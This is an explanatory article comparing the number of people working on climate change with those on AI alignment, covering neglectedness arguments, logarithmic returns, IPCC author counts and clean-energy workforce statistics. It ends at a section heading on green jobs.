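# How many people work on climate change and how many on AI alignment

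## Why count the people working on a problem?

Climate change is the warming of the Earth caused by human emissions of greenhouse gases, together with its effects on weather, oceans and living things. AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, which also includes research on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and robustness (keeping a model's behaviour reliable in unfamiliar conditions) when the purpose is to prevent serious harm. Non-technical AI safety is policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy work with the same purpose.

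Far more people work on climate change than on AI safety. Some career advisers argue that a newcomer achieves more in a small field than in a large one, because the best opportunities are still open. Whether they are right depends on how many people work in each field and on how well a field's size predicts a newcomer's effect.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Counting the people working on a problem comes from a method for comparing problems that have little in common. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grantmaking project that became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. According to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Karnofsky's version had three criteria: importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness", which most writers now call neglectedness. Importance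 is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how far extra resources would advance a solution. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem, as a guide to how much one more unit would achieve.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates the last criterion with cancer and tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. Tuberculosis therefore receives much less funding per death.

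In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, turned the three criteria into quantities, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, adopted his version:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, because the intermediate units cancel. Estimating importance and tractability takes judgement, often a great deal of it, while measuring neglectedness is mostly a matter of counting. If N people work on a problem, one more person is an increase of 1/N, so adding one person grows a field of 1,000 by 0.1% and a field of 20,000 by 0.005%.

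### The 1/N rule

Counting the people working on a problem is informative only if we assume something about how progress depends on their number. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* explains the general idea with fruit-picking, where people take the low-hanging fruit first and each later piece takes more effort. Returns therefore diminish, but the analogy doesn't show how fast. The usual assumption is that they diminish logarithmically, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the most likely answer.

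Write P for total progress on a problem, N for the number of people working on it, and k for a constant that reflects how important and how tractable the problem is. Then

P = k × ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more person adds k × (ln(N + 1) − ln N), which for any sizeable N is very nearly k/N. Each doubling of the field adds the same amount, about 0.69k, whether it takes 1,000 new people or 20,000.

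If two problems have the same k, but 1,000 people work on one and 20,000 on the other, a newcomer adds k/1,000 to the small field or k/20,000 to the large one, so they achieve twenty times as much in the small field. If 1,000 newcomers arrive together, they add 0.69k to the small field or about 0.05k to the large one, and the ratio falls to 14. The ratio of 20 therefore holds for one person choosing a career, but overstates the small field's advantage for a government or foundation that can move thousands of people.

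Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns* and a companion post on the theory, explains the logarithmic curve by treating a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. Suppose there are ten problems that each take one year of work, ten that each take ten years and ten that each take a hundred. Solving the easy batch takes 10 years of work, the middle batch 100 and the hard batch 1,000. If hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, each batch yields the same benefit for ten times as much work as the one before, which makes the curve logarithmic.

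The result does not depend much on researchers knowing which problems to tackle first. Cotton-Barratt tested this in a spreadsheet model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, where people worked on all of them in parallel as if they didn't know which were harder. After 1,000 units of work, the marginal return (what one additional unit achieves) had fallen to about a quarter of its level at 200 units, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

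There is also some evidence from real fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt grants that running out of easy targets may not fully explain it. He also says returns may be higher than logarithmic at the very start of a field and lower near its end. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that counting first-rate contributors is a rough measure of progress. But if progress in both example fields grew with the square root of N, a newcomer's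 advantage in the small one would be a factor of about 4.5 rather than 20.

A headcount also records only who is working now, whereas Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns all the work that people have ever put into a field. Two fields of 1,000 people look equally neglected by headcount, even if one has been that size for thirty years and the other for two. The older field has had 30,000 person-years of work, and presumably more of its easy problems are already solved. Oesterheld (2020) makes the general point that resources already invested are easy to measure but hard to translate into an estimate of what the next unit will achieve.

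### When a small field is not a better bet

The 1/N rule holds importance and tractability fixed, but sometimes a field is small because they are low. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that neglectedness is a weak guide when other people share one's values, know the facts and act fairly rationally. Such people would already have moved to the better opportunities, so an empty field would be empty for good reason. 80,000 Hours agrees that the size of a field is a good guide only if others neglect it for bad reasons. It thinks they often do, because society is far from efficient at directing effort to good causes, and in particular because most people undervalue future generations. Headcounts are less informative for a reader who doubts this.

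Some problems also yield almost all their value only when they are solved. *Against neglectedness*, another post on the forum, calls these clustered value problems and argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to them. People may still do the easy parts first, but if a breakthrough needs a fixed amount of work, the late hours are as necessary as the early ones. If a half-solution to alignment is worth next to nothing, then k/N is the wrong formula for it.

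The rule also doesn't imply that two fields should be the same size. Oehlsen (2024), describing how Open Philanthropy chose among causes in global health and wellbeing, pairs the framework with a second principle, equalizing marginal returns. Under this principle, resources are moved until the next unit does as much good in one place as in another. If returns are logarithmic, that happens when people are divided between problems in proportion to k, which combines importance and tractability. Having twenty times as many people on climate change as on AI alignment would be exactly right if k were twenty times as large for climate change.

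80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where every two points stand for a factor of ten. For neglectedness, a field with 1,000 full-time staff gets 6 points and one with 10,000 gets 4, so a twentyfold gap in staff comes to about 2.6 points. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when total scores differ by 4 or more, and treats a difference of 3 or less as close to a tie. If two problems differed only in neglectedness, one field would have to be a hundred times the size of the other to give that confidence.

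### The Nature Conservancy as a yardstick

80,000 Hours makes this argument about AI in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. It estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A 2025 analysis found 1,100, but 80,000 Hours thinks this is too low because the analysis covered only organisations that label their work "AI safety". It estimates that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks, not all of them on the risk that AI systems seek power. It says far more people work on climate change or environmental protection, and compares its estimate with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an American conservation charity. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also published by 80,000 Hours, repeats the comparison, adds the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000 staff, and concludes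 that each additional person working on AI risks "can make a bigger difference".

The comparison gives a sense of scale: everyone who works on major AI risks would fit on the payroll of one large charity or a mid-sized company. But it doesn't measure the gap between the two fields. It compares a few thousand people with 3,000 to 4,000, a ratio of about one, so the 1/N rule would give a newcomer no advantage. The whole difference comes from the "many other environmental organisations" that 80,000 Hours mentions but does not count.

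The charity's staff are also mostly not climate researchers. Its mission, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Who We Are*, is to conserve "the lands and waters on which all life depends". The Nature Conservancy's *Our Science* gives about 1,000 science staff, between a quarter and a third of the total that 80,000 Hours uses, from some 60 disciplines. Two of the charity's six main goals for 2030 are expressly about climate: avoiding or storing 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and helping 100 million people at risk from climate-related emergencies. The other four concern oceans, land, fresh water and local communities. Much of this work also helps the climate, since forests and wetlands store carbon, but a biologist who surveys fish in the Amazon is not a climate researcher in any ordinary sense.

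Even the number of people who work at the Nature Conservancy is uncertain. 80,000 Hours reports two figures in a footnote, 4,459 from the database Cause IQ and 3,000 from Zippia. *How many employees work at Nature Conservancy?*, by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, gives 6,489 for 2026, more than twice the lowest figure. Growth explains little of the difference, because Revelio Labs estimates that the workforce has grown by only 10% since 2023. Estimates for a whole field deserve at least as much caution as these estimates for a single charity.

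### Headcount, full-time equivalents and layers

Counts differ partly because some measure headcount and others measure full-time equivalents (FTE). A headcount is the number of people who do some work on a problem, whatever share of their time it takes. One FTE is one person's full working time for a year, so two people working half time make one FTE. If 200 people work on a problem full time and 800 give it a quarter of their time, the field has a headcount of 1,000 and a size of 400 FTE.

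The 1/N rule is about resources, so FTE is a better measure than headcount, and the 80,000 Hours scoring table uses full-time staff. But headcounts are much easier to get, because author lists and staff pages give names without hours. The two measures give the same ratio between fields if people in both spend the same average share of their time on the problem. If a climate headcount is twenty times an AI safety headcount, but the climate people average half their time on the subject and the AI safety people all of it, the gap in FTE is tenfold.

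It matters just as much which people go into the count. Each field has three layers, and each layer contains the one before it.

| Layer | Climate change | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A glaciologist who models the loss of ice | A computer scientist who tests whether a model deceives its users |
| Everyone paid to work on the problem | Also an official who negotiates emissions targets, or a campaigner against coal | Also a governance analyst, or the office manager of a safety institute |
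| Everyone whose work bears on the problem | Also a technician who services wind turbines | Also a product engineer who makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably |

The widest layer includes what 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort, which is work by people who have other motives or are tackling a neighbouring problem. In its example, few researchers study how to prevent the causes of ageing, but biomedical research as a whole is enormous and probably accounts for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort when it assesses tractability, because doubling direct effort will solve less if others have already tried many of the promising approaches. AI safety also benefits from indirect effort. 80,000 Hours lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety method.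 This training also improves the product, so companies have reason to pay for it whether or not they worry about catastrophe.

The Nature Conservancy comparison mixes these layers. It compares people who work on major AI risks with a charity's entire staff, whatever each employee does. It also compares a narrow problem with a broad one, environmental protection. 80,000 Hours itself warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to come out ahead in such comparisons, so "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health". The same applies to comparing alignment researchers with everyone who works on climate change. A fair comparison would match alignment researchers with climate researchers, and wind-turbine technicians with people in the AI industry whose jobs make systems safer as a by-product.

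## How many people research climate change?

There seems to be no official census of climate researchers, partly because it is hard to decide whom to include. Any count would include a scientist who builds climate models. But a crop scientist who breeds wheat for dry soils may write one paper in five about climate change and the rest about ordinary droughts, so some counts would include her and others would not.

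Estimates therefore rely on records of researchers' work. Most researchers publish papers, so one method is a bibliometric count, which estimates the size of a field from the number of distinct authors who publish in it. Some researchers also help write or review the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research, so another method is to count those contributors. Estimates range from 664 to 1.6 million, depending on the method.

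### The 1.6 million authors in Cosmos

The largest figure comes from Cosmos, a database of climate literature that Carbon Brief, a British website on climate science and policy, launched in June 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos*, its team began by extracting the reference lists from every working group report and special report that the IPCC has published since 1990. It looked up each reference in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic works, and collected the references of those works too. It used Google Scholar to find publications that cite an IPCC report. It also added every study from 22 climate journals up to the end of 2025, along with everything those studies cite.

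| Set of publications in Cosmos | Distinct publications |
|---|---|
| Works that IPCC reports cite | 106,782 |
| Works that those works cite in turn | 1,383,877 |
| Works that cite an IPCC report | 167,740 |
| Studies in 22 climate journals | 51,804 |
| Works that the journal studies cite | 641,917 |

The sets overlap, so their sizes add up to more than the 1,816,639 distinct publications in the database. Those publications have more than 1.6 million distinct authors.

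Most of these authors are not climate researchers. About three-quarters of the publications are works that the IPCC's own sources cite, and a climate study can cite work from almost any field. If an IPCC chapter cites a study of coral bleaching, and that study cites a statistics handbook, Cosmos includes the handbook's authors. Carbon Brief acknowledges that not every paper in the database is about climate change. It wanted to capture the research that climate knowledge depends on, such as the handbook.

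Cosmos also covers all periods. Its oldest entry is a 1483 Latin translation of Theophrastus's *Enquiry into Plants*, and many of the more recent authors have retired or died. Carbon Brief's *Cosmos 500* ranks authors by how often other publications in the database cite them. Phil Jones, an emeritus professor who assembled temperature records, is second, and Francis Stuart Chapin III, a retired ecologist, is third. The highest-ranked woman is Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who died in 2012. Of these three, only Jones might be counted as working today, since he still helps update one of his datasets every month.

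When Carbon Brief (2026) announced the ranking, it wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of experts rather than 1.6 million, which may just be loose wording. The 1.6 million is not a strict upper limit either. For example, the database omits a recent medical journal paper on heat deaths if the paper doesn't cite the IPCC and nothing in the core sets cites it. But the statisticians, botanists and dead people in the database surely far outnumber the researchers it misses this way.

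### Narrower sets of papers

The 167,740 publications that cite an IPCC report come closer to a list of climate research, since each makes at least some connection to climate change. Some are mainly about other subjects. A paper on battery chemistry, for example, may cite the IPCC only in its first sentence, to explain why batteries matter. The list also misses some climate research, because a specialist on clouds may cite only the original studies, not the IPCC's assessment of them.

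The 51,804 studies in climate journals are a stricter selection. Hardly anyone would dispute that a paper in *Nature Climate Change* or *Climate Policy* is climate research, but many climate researchers publish elsewhere. Carbon Brief left out *Nature*, *Science* and other journals with a wider scope because it expected its other sets to catch most of their climate papers. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) lists the ten journals that the IPCC's last report on physical science cited most. Carbon Brief's 22 journals include only three of these ten, and they don't include *Geophysical Research Letters*, which tops the list.

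Carbon Brief gives the number of authors only for the whole database, which has 1.6 million authors and 1.8 million publications, or about 0.9 distinct authors per publication. The ratio is low because many people appear on more than one publication. Applying it to the narrower sets gives about 150,000 authors for the publications that cite the IPCC and about 46,000 for the climate journals. The true numbers are probably higher, because authors usually recur less often in a small collection than in a large one, but specialists who publish repeatedly in the same few journals would lower them.

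Even exact numbers would be totals for several decades. The oldest of the 22 journals, *Climatic Change*, began in 1977. A doctoral student who published one paper there in 1985 and then left the field still counts as an author.

### How many people publish in a single year?

The number of papers published in a single year is a better guide to how many people work on climate change now. *The overwhelming growth of climate change science*, an article in the climate research newsletter Report Earth, compares two counts. Danial Khojasteh, then at the University of New South Wales, searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. He found that researchers now publish more than 14,000 climate studies a year, and that the number grew by over 10% a year between 1990 and 2021. An earlier study led by Max Callaghan of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research found over 40,000 publications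 in 2018.

Callaghan told Report Earth that the main difference appears to be where each team looked for its search terms. Searching only titles finds papers that are mainly about climate change, while including abstracts and keywords adds papers that mention it among other topics, and some of those papers are relevant too. "There is no perfect query," he said, because every search has to balance finding all the relevant papers against excluding irrelevant ones.

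Turning papers into people takes two more numbers, the average number of authors on a paper and the average number of climate papers that each author has in the year:

authors = papers × authors per paper / papers per author

As an illustration, if a climate paper has five authors and each author appears on two climate papers a year, 14,000 papers would come from 14,000 × 5 / 2 = 35,000 people, and 40,000 papers would come from 100,000. If each author appears on only one paper, the results double to 70,000 and 200,000. These are the highest possible results with five authors per paper, because everyone counted has at least one paper.

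The wider search is also out of date. If the literature it covers kept growing at 10% a year, the totals would have risen from 40,000 papers and 100,000 authors in 2018 to about 71,000 papers and nearly 180,000 authors in 2024.

The common figure of "tens of thousands" of climate researchers is therefore reasonable for people who publish, in a given year, a paper with climate change in its title. It is probably too low if the field includes everyone who publishes a paper that mentions climate change in its abstract. A more precise estimate would require measuring the number of authors per paper and of papers per author. Existing lists of leading researchers don't help to estimate the total. In 2021, for example, Reuters ranked the 1,000 "most influential" climate scientists by their papers, citations and public attention, but Reuters chose the number 1,000, so it doesn't reflect the size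 of the field.

These figures are also headcounts, so they would be lower in full-time equivalents (FTE). Someone with two climate papers in a year may spend most of that year on other subjects. If the average author spends half their working time on climate change, 35,000 people equal 17,500 FTE. That share is a guess, but an average close to full time seems unlikely because the count includes every co-author.

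Author counts are also wrong in two ways, because they include people such as statisticians who helped with one analysis and students who have since left research, but leave out most of the technicians who maintain weather stations and supercomputers, and anyone who published nothing that year. Their accuracy also depends on telling apart people who share a name.

Researchers who don't publish in English are especially easy to miss. More than 97% of the publications in Cosmos are in English. According to Connors and colleagues, only about 11 of 13,500 references in the IPCC's last report on physical science were in another language. A fifth of the IPCC authors who answered the question said their chapter had considered non-English literature, so part of the gap comes from authors' decisions about what to cite.

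### Who writes and reviews the IPCC's reports

The IPCC's numbers are much smaller because they include only the people who work on its reports. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. In each assessment cycle, which lasts five to seven years, three working groups each produce one main report. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation (ways to limit emissions). The sixth set of reports (AR6) was complete in March 2023, and the seventh (AR7) should be complete by late 2029.

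In AR6, each chapter of the Working Group I report had two or three coordinating lead authors, who ran the team, and 12 to 15 lead authors. The IPCC's *Tasks and Responsibilities for Lead Authors, Coordinating Lead Authors, Contributing Authors* (2024) makes lead authors responsible for producing particular sections. Two or three review editors checked that the chapter team dealt properly with comments on its drafts. News reports that give the number of IPCC "authors" usually count all three roles, although review editors don't write the chapters.

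Many more people help. Chapter teams recruit contributing authors to supply specific knowledge. IPCC's *How Early Career Research Scientists can contribute* (2019) also mentions chapter scientists, who support the author teams. Expert reviewers comment on the drafts. Connors and colleagues give most of the numbers for Working Group I in AR6, and an IPCC infographic gives the number of expert reviewers.

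| Role in Working Group I, AR6 | People |
|---|---|
| Coordinating lead authors | 31 |
| Lead authors | 167 |
| Review editors | 36 |
| Contributing authors | 615 |
| Expert reviewers | 1,891 |

The first three rows add up to the official total of 234. Of the 615 contributing authors, 135 were also lead or coordinating lead authors of the same report, which leaves 480 others. About 714 people therefore worked on the report as authors, editors or contributors, three times the official total.

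The reviewers are a looser group, and some may do no climate research. The IPCC (2024) encourages "every interested expert" to comment, and in the fifth assessment people could register by declaring their own expertise. Experts and governments submitted 206,478 comments across AR6. Working Group I received about 40 comments per expert reviewer on its first two drafts. If the other two groups received comments at the same rate, they had about 1,400 reviewers each, and the three groups together had about 4,700. The number of distinct people would be smaller, because some reviewed for more than one group. The rate is also rough, since governments wrote some of the comments on the second draft.

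People who want to become IPCC authors apply through their country's "national focal point", often the ministry of environment or the weather service, which sends a selection of candidates to the IPCC (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Observer organisations, such as international bodies of scientists, can also nominate people. The IPCC Bureau, which consists of the chair, the vice-chairs and the co-chairs of the working groups, then chooses the authors.

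The IPCC (2025) appointed 664 coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors for AR7, 18% of the 3,771 nominees. It puts the comparable number for AR6 at 721, but an IPCC (2024) factsheet gives 743, from about 2,827 nominations. Adding up the separate AR6 reports gives a third total of 782, with 234 people for Working Group I and, according to the Met Office's *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*, 270 for Working Group II and 278 for Working Group III. According to the factsheet, numbers change as experts join or resign, which probably explains much of the difference.

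These totals cover only the main reports, but the sixth cycle also produced three special reports. GERICS, a German climate service centre, gives 91 authors for the report on 1.5°C of warming in its guide *IPCC made easy* (2023), and 104 for the report on the ocean and frozen regions in *IPCC AR6 made easy*. Some people worked on both a special report and a main one, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

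### What 664 part-time authors come to in full-time work

The IPCC pays none of these experts. Their time comes out of their ordinary jobs, or their evenings. Converting it into FTE takes the number of people, the months each of them gives, and the number of years over which they give them:

FTE = people × months per person / (12 × years)

The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, told prospective AR7 authors that a coordinating lead author should plan for 2.5 to 3 months of work over three years, and a review editor for 15 to 20 days a year. It gave no figure for lead authors, who made up more than two-thirds of the Working Group I team in AR6. The three-year period roughly matches the IPCC (2025) timetable for Working Group I, which runs from the selection of authors in mid-2025 to approval of the report in May 2028.

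If all 664 people work three months each, the total is 664 × 3 / 36, or about 55 FTE. At 2.5 months each, it is about 46 FTE.

Both results are probably too low. Over three years, the review editors' 15 to 20 days a year add up to 45 to 60 days, almost as much as the InterAcademy Partnership suggests for coordinating lead authors. Yet PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations* (2025) describes a review editor's commitment as smaller than a lead author's. Authors also have to attend four week-long meetings, which take up about a third of three working months, not counting the time they spend reading papers and answering comments.

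Slade, Pathak and colleagues, who worked as IPCC support staff, report in *Back to basics for the IPCC* that authors in the earlier AR6 cycle also gave "time well beyond initial expectations". Two of them spent hundreds of hours in virtual meetings, according to Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free*. The pandemic made AR6 unusual, but Peter Thorne, a coordinating lead author in AR7 and an author in two earlier cycles, also describes authorship as "a substantial undertaking" in IPCC's *Hello (again) from Working Group II!*. He advises authors to agree with their employers and funders on when the work will be heaviest.

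| Time that each person gives over the three years | FTE for 664 people |
|---|---|
| 2.5 months in total | 46 |
| 3 months in total | 55 |
| One day a week | 133 |
| Half of all working time | 332 |

One day a week is an assumption, but it fits these accounts better than three months in total. It also ignores that some authors do far more than their share, while others drop out or contribute little. Slade and colleagues say the IPCC seldom removed such people from the author list.

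All these figures measure only time spent on the reports. A lead author who spends one day a week on the IPCC and four on her own climate research works on climate change full time. If most of the 664 are like her, they represent several hundred FTE of climate work. Comparing the 55 FTE with the full-time staff of another field would therefore make these 664 people look like a group a twelfth of the size.

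### Why the IPCC samples the field

The number of IPCC authors depends mainly on how many people a report needs. According to the New Zealand Ministry for the Environment's *Call for experts for IPCC*, between 100 and 250 experts oversee a report, depending on its scope. More authors would require more travel grants and larger venues, and Connors and colleagues add that larger teams are harder to coordinate.

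IPCC author teams have grown much more slowly than the literature. Connors and colleagues report that between the Working Group I reports of 2007 and 2021, the number of papers tagged "climate change" in ten leading journals rose by more than 500%, while author teams grew by 140%. The teams shrank between the fifth and sixth assessments. Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* gives about 100 authors for the first assessment in 1990 and more than 700 for the sixth, a sevenfold increase. Over the same period, the number of references in the reports rose from 2,315 to 82,523, almost 36 times as many, according to Carbon Brief's Cosmos team.

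The number of IPCC authors can be a misleading measure of how many people research climate change. Between the two latest cycles, AR6 and AR7, it fell by 8%, from 721 to 664, while the number of nominees rose by a third.

The authors are not a random sample of the field either. The Bureau looks for a range of expertise and a balance of regions, of women and men, and of newcomers and people with IPCC experience. Tandon found that 42% of the AR7 authors work at institutions in the global south and 46% are women, compared with 4% and 10% in the Cosmos 500. That ranking is also a poor sample, because citations build up over a career and so favour older researchers, who are more often men from rich countries. The shares for the whole field are probably somewhere in between.

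Politics affects who gets nominated. Tandon reports that the number of authors at US institutions fell from 74 in AR6 to 55 in AR7. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, went from eight authors to one, who was due to retire in April 2025. These changes followed disruption to the usual process for nominating US federal scientists, and reports that President Trump had ordered the agency's scientists to stop work on IPCC assessments. Scientists who miss out on a nomination may still be doing the same research, although recent cuts threaten some of their jobs. Slade and colleagues note that many other countries nominate nobody.

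Governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people whom they considered qualified and who were willing to work unpaid for about three years, so there must be at least several thousand climate researchers. If 35,000 people publish in the field each year, about one in nine was nominated and one in fifty became an author. Those shares seem plausible for such a demanding job, but so would the shares in a field of 100,000, which would be about a third as large.

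## How many engineers, officials and campaigners work on climate change?

Most people who work on climate change don't publish papers about it. Engineers develop cheaper batteries, officials write emissions rules, campaigners press for stricter ones, and electricians connect solar farms to the grid. Figures are easiest to find for the electricians, because labour statistics sort people by industry and occupation rather than by the problem they work on. Estimates for the other groups are rougher, although their work is more like AI safety work.

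### Energy research and development

Energy research and development (R&D) is the closest of these jobs to climate research. It takes place in national laboratories, universities and companies, and ranges from battery chemistry to turbine blade testing. Some people in energy R&D publish papers and may already be among the climate authors, but company engineers often publish nothing.

Official statistics do cover research staff, but usually by employer, industry or scientific field. A chemist in a carmaker's laboratory appears under car manufacturing whether she works on batteries or on paint. Research budgets are more often available by purpose, and a budget gives a rough number of people:

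FTE = budget × share spent on staff / yearly cost per person

A laboratory with $1 billion a year can employ 4,000 FTE if it spends 60% of the money on staff and each person costs $150,000, including pensions and other employment costs. If it spends 40% on staff, at $200,000 each, it can employ 2,000. On these assumptions, every $10 billion of energy R&D pays for 20,000 to 40,000 people. For the same money, a demonstration plant would employ fewer, because much of its budget goes on steel and concrete, while a laboratory in a country with low wages would employ more. Some of the money also pays for research that doesn't help the climate, such as better ways of drilling for oil.

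The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that publishes energy statistics, uses a similar method to estimate the whole energy workforce. Its *World Energy Employment 2025* multiplies investment by the number of jobs that each million dollars supports. That number varies by region, because wages and productivity differ, and by technology, because some projects spend more on materials than others. For existing power plants, the IEA uses jobs per unit of capacity instead. It then checks the results against national statistics and company reports, whereas simply dividing a research budget involves no such check.

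ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, may employ about 2,000 engineers and scientists and about 5,000 FTE in total. These figures come from a list of large technical projects in the comments under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that estimates the size of the AI safety field. They are weak evidence, because the commenter got them from ChatGPT with web search. If they are roughly right, ITER alone employs more engineers and scientists than the 1,100 FTE that the post estimates for all of AI safety. Counting everyone on the project, rather than only the engineers and scientists, makes ITER's number two and a half times as large.

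### Officials and campaigners

Climate policy specialists work in national ministries, UN bodies, city governments, companies, think tanks and advocacy groups. Many also work on other issues. An official in a transport ministry, for example, may spend one day a week on vehicle emissions and four on road safety.

Nearly 200 governments belong to the UN climate convention. If the average government has the equivalent of 50 full-time staff working on climate policy, the total is about 10,000. If the average is 200, the total is about 40,000. A small island state may have only a handful of specialists and a large country several thousand, so the average depends heavily on a few big governments. Companies could add another 10,000 people if 10,000 firms each employed one full-time climate specialist. All these averages are guesses, but the true averages would have to be very low for the total to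 be only a few thousand.

The same problem of deciding whose work counts arises with advocacy groups. Two of the Nature Conservancy's six goals are about climate. If a third of its staff work towards those two, that is 1,000 to 2,200 people at one charity. The true share could be well above or below a third, because a charity doesn't divide its staff equally among its goals, and someone who protects a forest may serve several of them.

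One person can list the organisations working on AI safety and estimate the staff of each. The forum post does this for 49 non-technical organisations, using team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Doing the same for climate policy would mean going through the ministries of nearly 200 countries, as well as cities, companies and charities.

### The clean-energy workforce

The totals for the energy industry are much larger. The IEA estimates that 76 million people worked in energy in 2024, or one in every fifty workers in the world. It measures the workforce in full-time equivalents and includes its best estimate of informal workers.

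About half of these jobs are in fossil fuels and the machines that burn them. The IEA defines low-emissions energy to include renewable and nuclear power, electricity grids, batteries, electric vehicles, energy efficiency, and fuels such as modern bioenergy. Those parts of its total add up to about 39 million jobs.

| Part of the energy workforce in 2024 | Low-emissions jobs (millions) | Other jobs (millions) |
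|---|---|---|
| Fuel supply | 2.3 | 18.5 |
| Electricity generation | about 10.5 | about 3.7 |
| Grids and storage | 8.5 | 0 |
| Vehicles and their batteries | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| Energy efficiency | 14.3 | 0 |
| Mining of critical minerals | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | about 39 | about 37 |

The split for electricity generation is approximate because it relies on the IEA's statement that low-emissions technologies support nearly three times as many jobs as coal, gas and oil plants.

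Many of the 39 million do work that would exist without climate change. The IEA counts all grid jobs as low-emissions, even though grids also carry electricity from coal plants. The efficiency category includes nearly 6 million jobs in efficient appliances and lighting, compared with about 850,000 in renovating buildings to save energy. About three-quarters of vehicle manufacturing jobs are in making components, including windows and seats. A worker who sews car seats is added to the low-emissions total when her factory's customer switches to electric cars, even if her work stays the same.

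The total also depends on which categories the IEA includes. An earlier edition gave 67 million energy jobs, 35 million of them in clean energy, according to LatinAmerican Post's *Global energy jobs surge to 67 million fueled by clean technologies*. The 2025 edition puts clean energy jobs at 39 million, but it added efficient lighting and renewable heating and cooling in buildings, which together account for 5.8 million jobs, more than the whole increase.

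*Renewable energy and jobs* (2026), by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) and the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), gives a narrower estimate of at least 16.6 million jobs in renewable energy in 2024. The figure covers people "directly or indirectly employed", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *16.6 Million People Work In Renewable Energy?* (2026). For hydropower, it includes only direct jobs, according to Bioenergy International. Solar panels account for 7.3 million of the jobs, 4.2 million of them in China, according to OGN News' *Renewable energy jobs record minimal growth*.

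The nearest IEA equivalent, low-emissions electricity generation plus low-emissions fuels, comes to about 13 million jobs. This is smaller than IRENA's total even though it includes nuclear power. One likely reason is that the IEA leaves out most indirect jobs, counting only those at suppliers that manufacture key energy equipment.

### How many of these jobs need engineering or research skills?

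The 2025 edition is the first to break down the IEA's estimates by occupation. The breakdown covers all 76 million workers, including those in fossil fuels.

| Occupation | Workers (millions) | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and engineers | 7.8 | 10% | Nuclear engineer |
| Managers | 4.3 | 6% | Manager of a solar project |
| Technicians | 8.6 | 11% | Battery technician |
| Skilled trades | 18.9 | 25% | Electrician, welder |
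| Machine operators and assemblers | 13.9 | 18% | Power plant operator |
| Administrative workers | 5.3 | 7% | Inventory clerk |
| Service and sales workers | 4.4 | 6% | Salesperson |
| Agricultural workers | 0.8 | about 1% | Forestry worker supplying wood for bioenergy |
| Elementary occupations | 12.1 | 16% | Manual handler |

About a tenth of the workforce therefore has a job that normally requires a degree in engineering or another professional subject. Adding technicians raises the share with advanced technical skills to about a fifth. The IEA's broader category of "applied technical workers" makes up 54% of the workforce, but most of them are tradespeople and machine operators.

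Researchers have no separate line and count as professionals, as do engineers who design individual wind farms and, under the international classification that the IEA follows, accountants and lawyers. If low-emissions energy has the same share of professionals as the whole sector, about 4 million of its 39 million workers are professionals. The share may be lower in solar and wind, because up to 28% of workers in construction-heavy industries such as renewables and batteries are in elementary or agricultural jobs.

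Only some of those 4 million develop new technology. If one in a hundred do, that is 40,000 people, roughly as many as the 35,000 who might publish a paper with "climate change" in its title in a given year. If one in twenty do, it is 200,000. Both shares are guesses, but energy R&D could easily employ as many people as academic climate research, or several times more.

These totals overlap very little with the counts of officials and academics. The IEA's categories cover mining, farming for bioenergy, manufacturing, construction, utilities, business services, trade and transport, but not public administration or education, so the 76 million excludes ministries and universities. It probably excludes campaigners too, because the IEA counts only people who build or operate energy projects or make the equipment for them.

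### The dispute over green jobs

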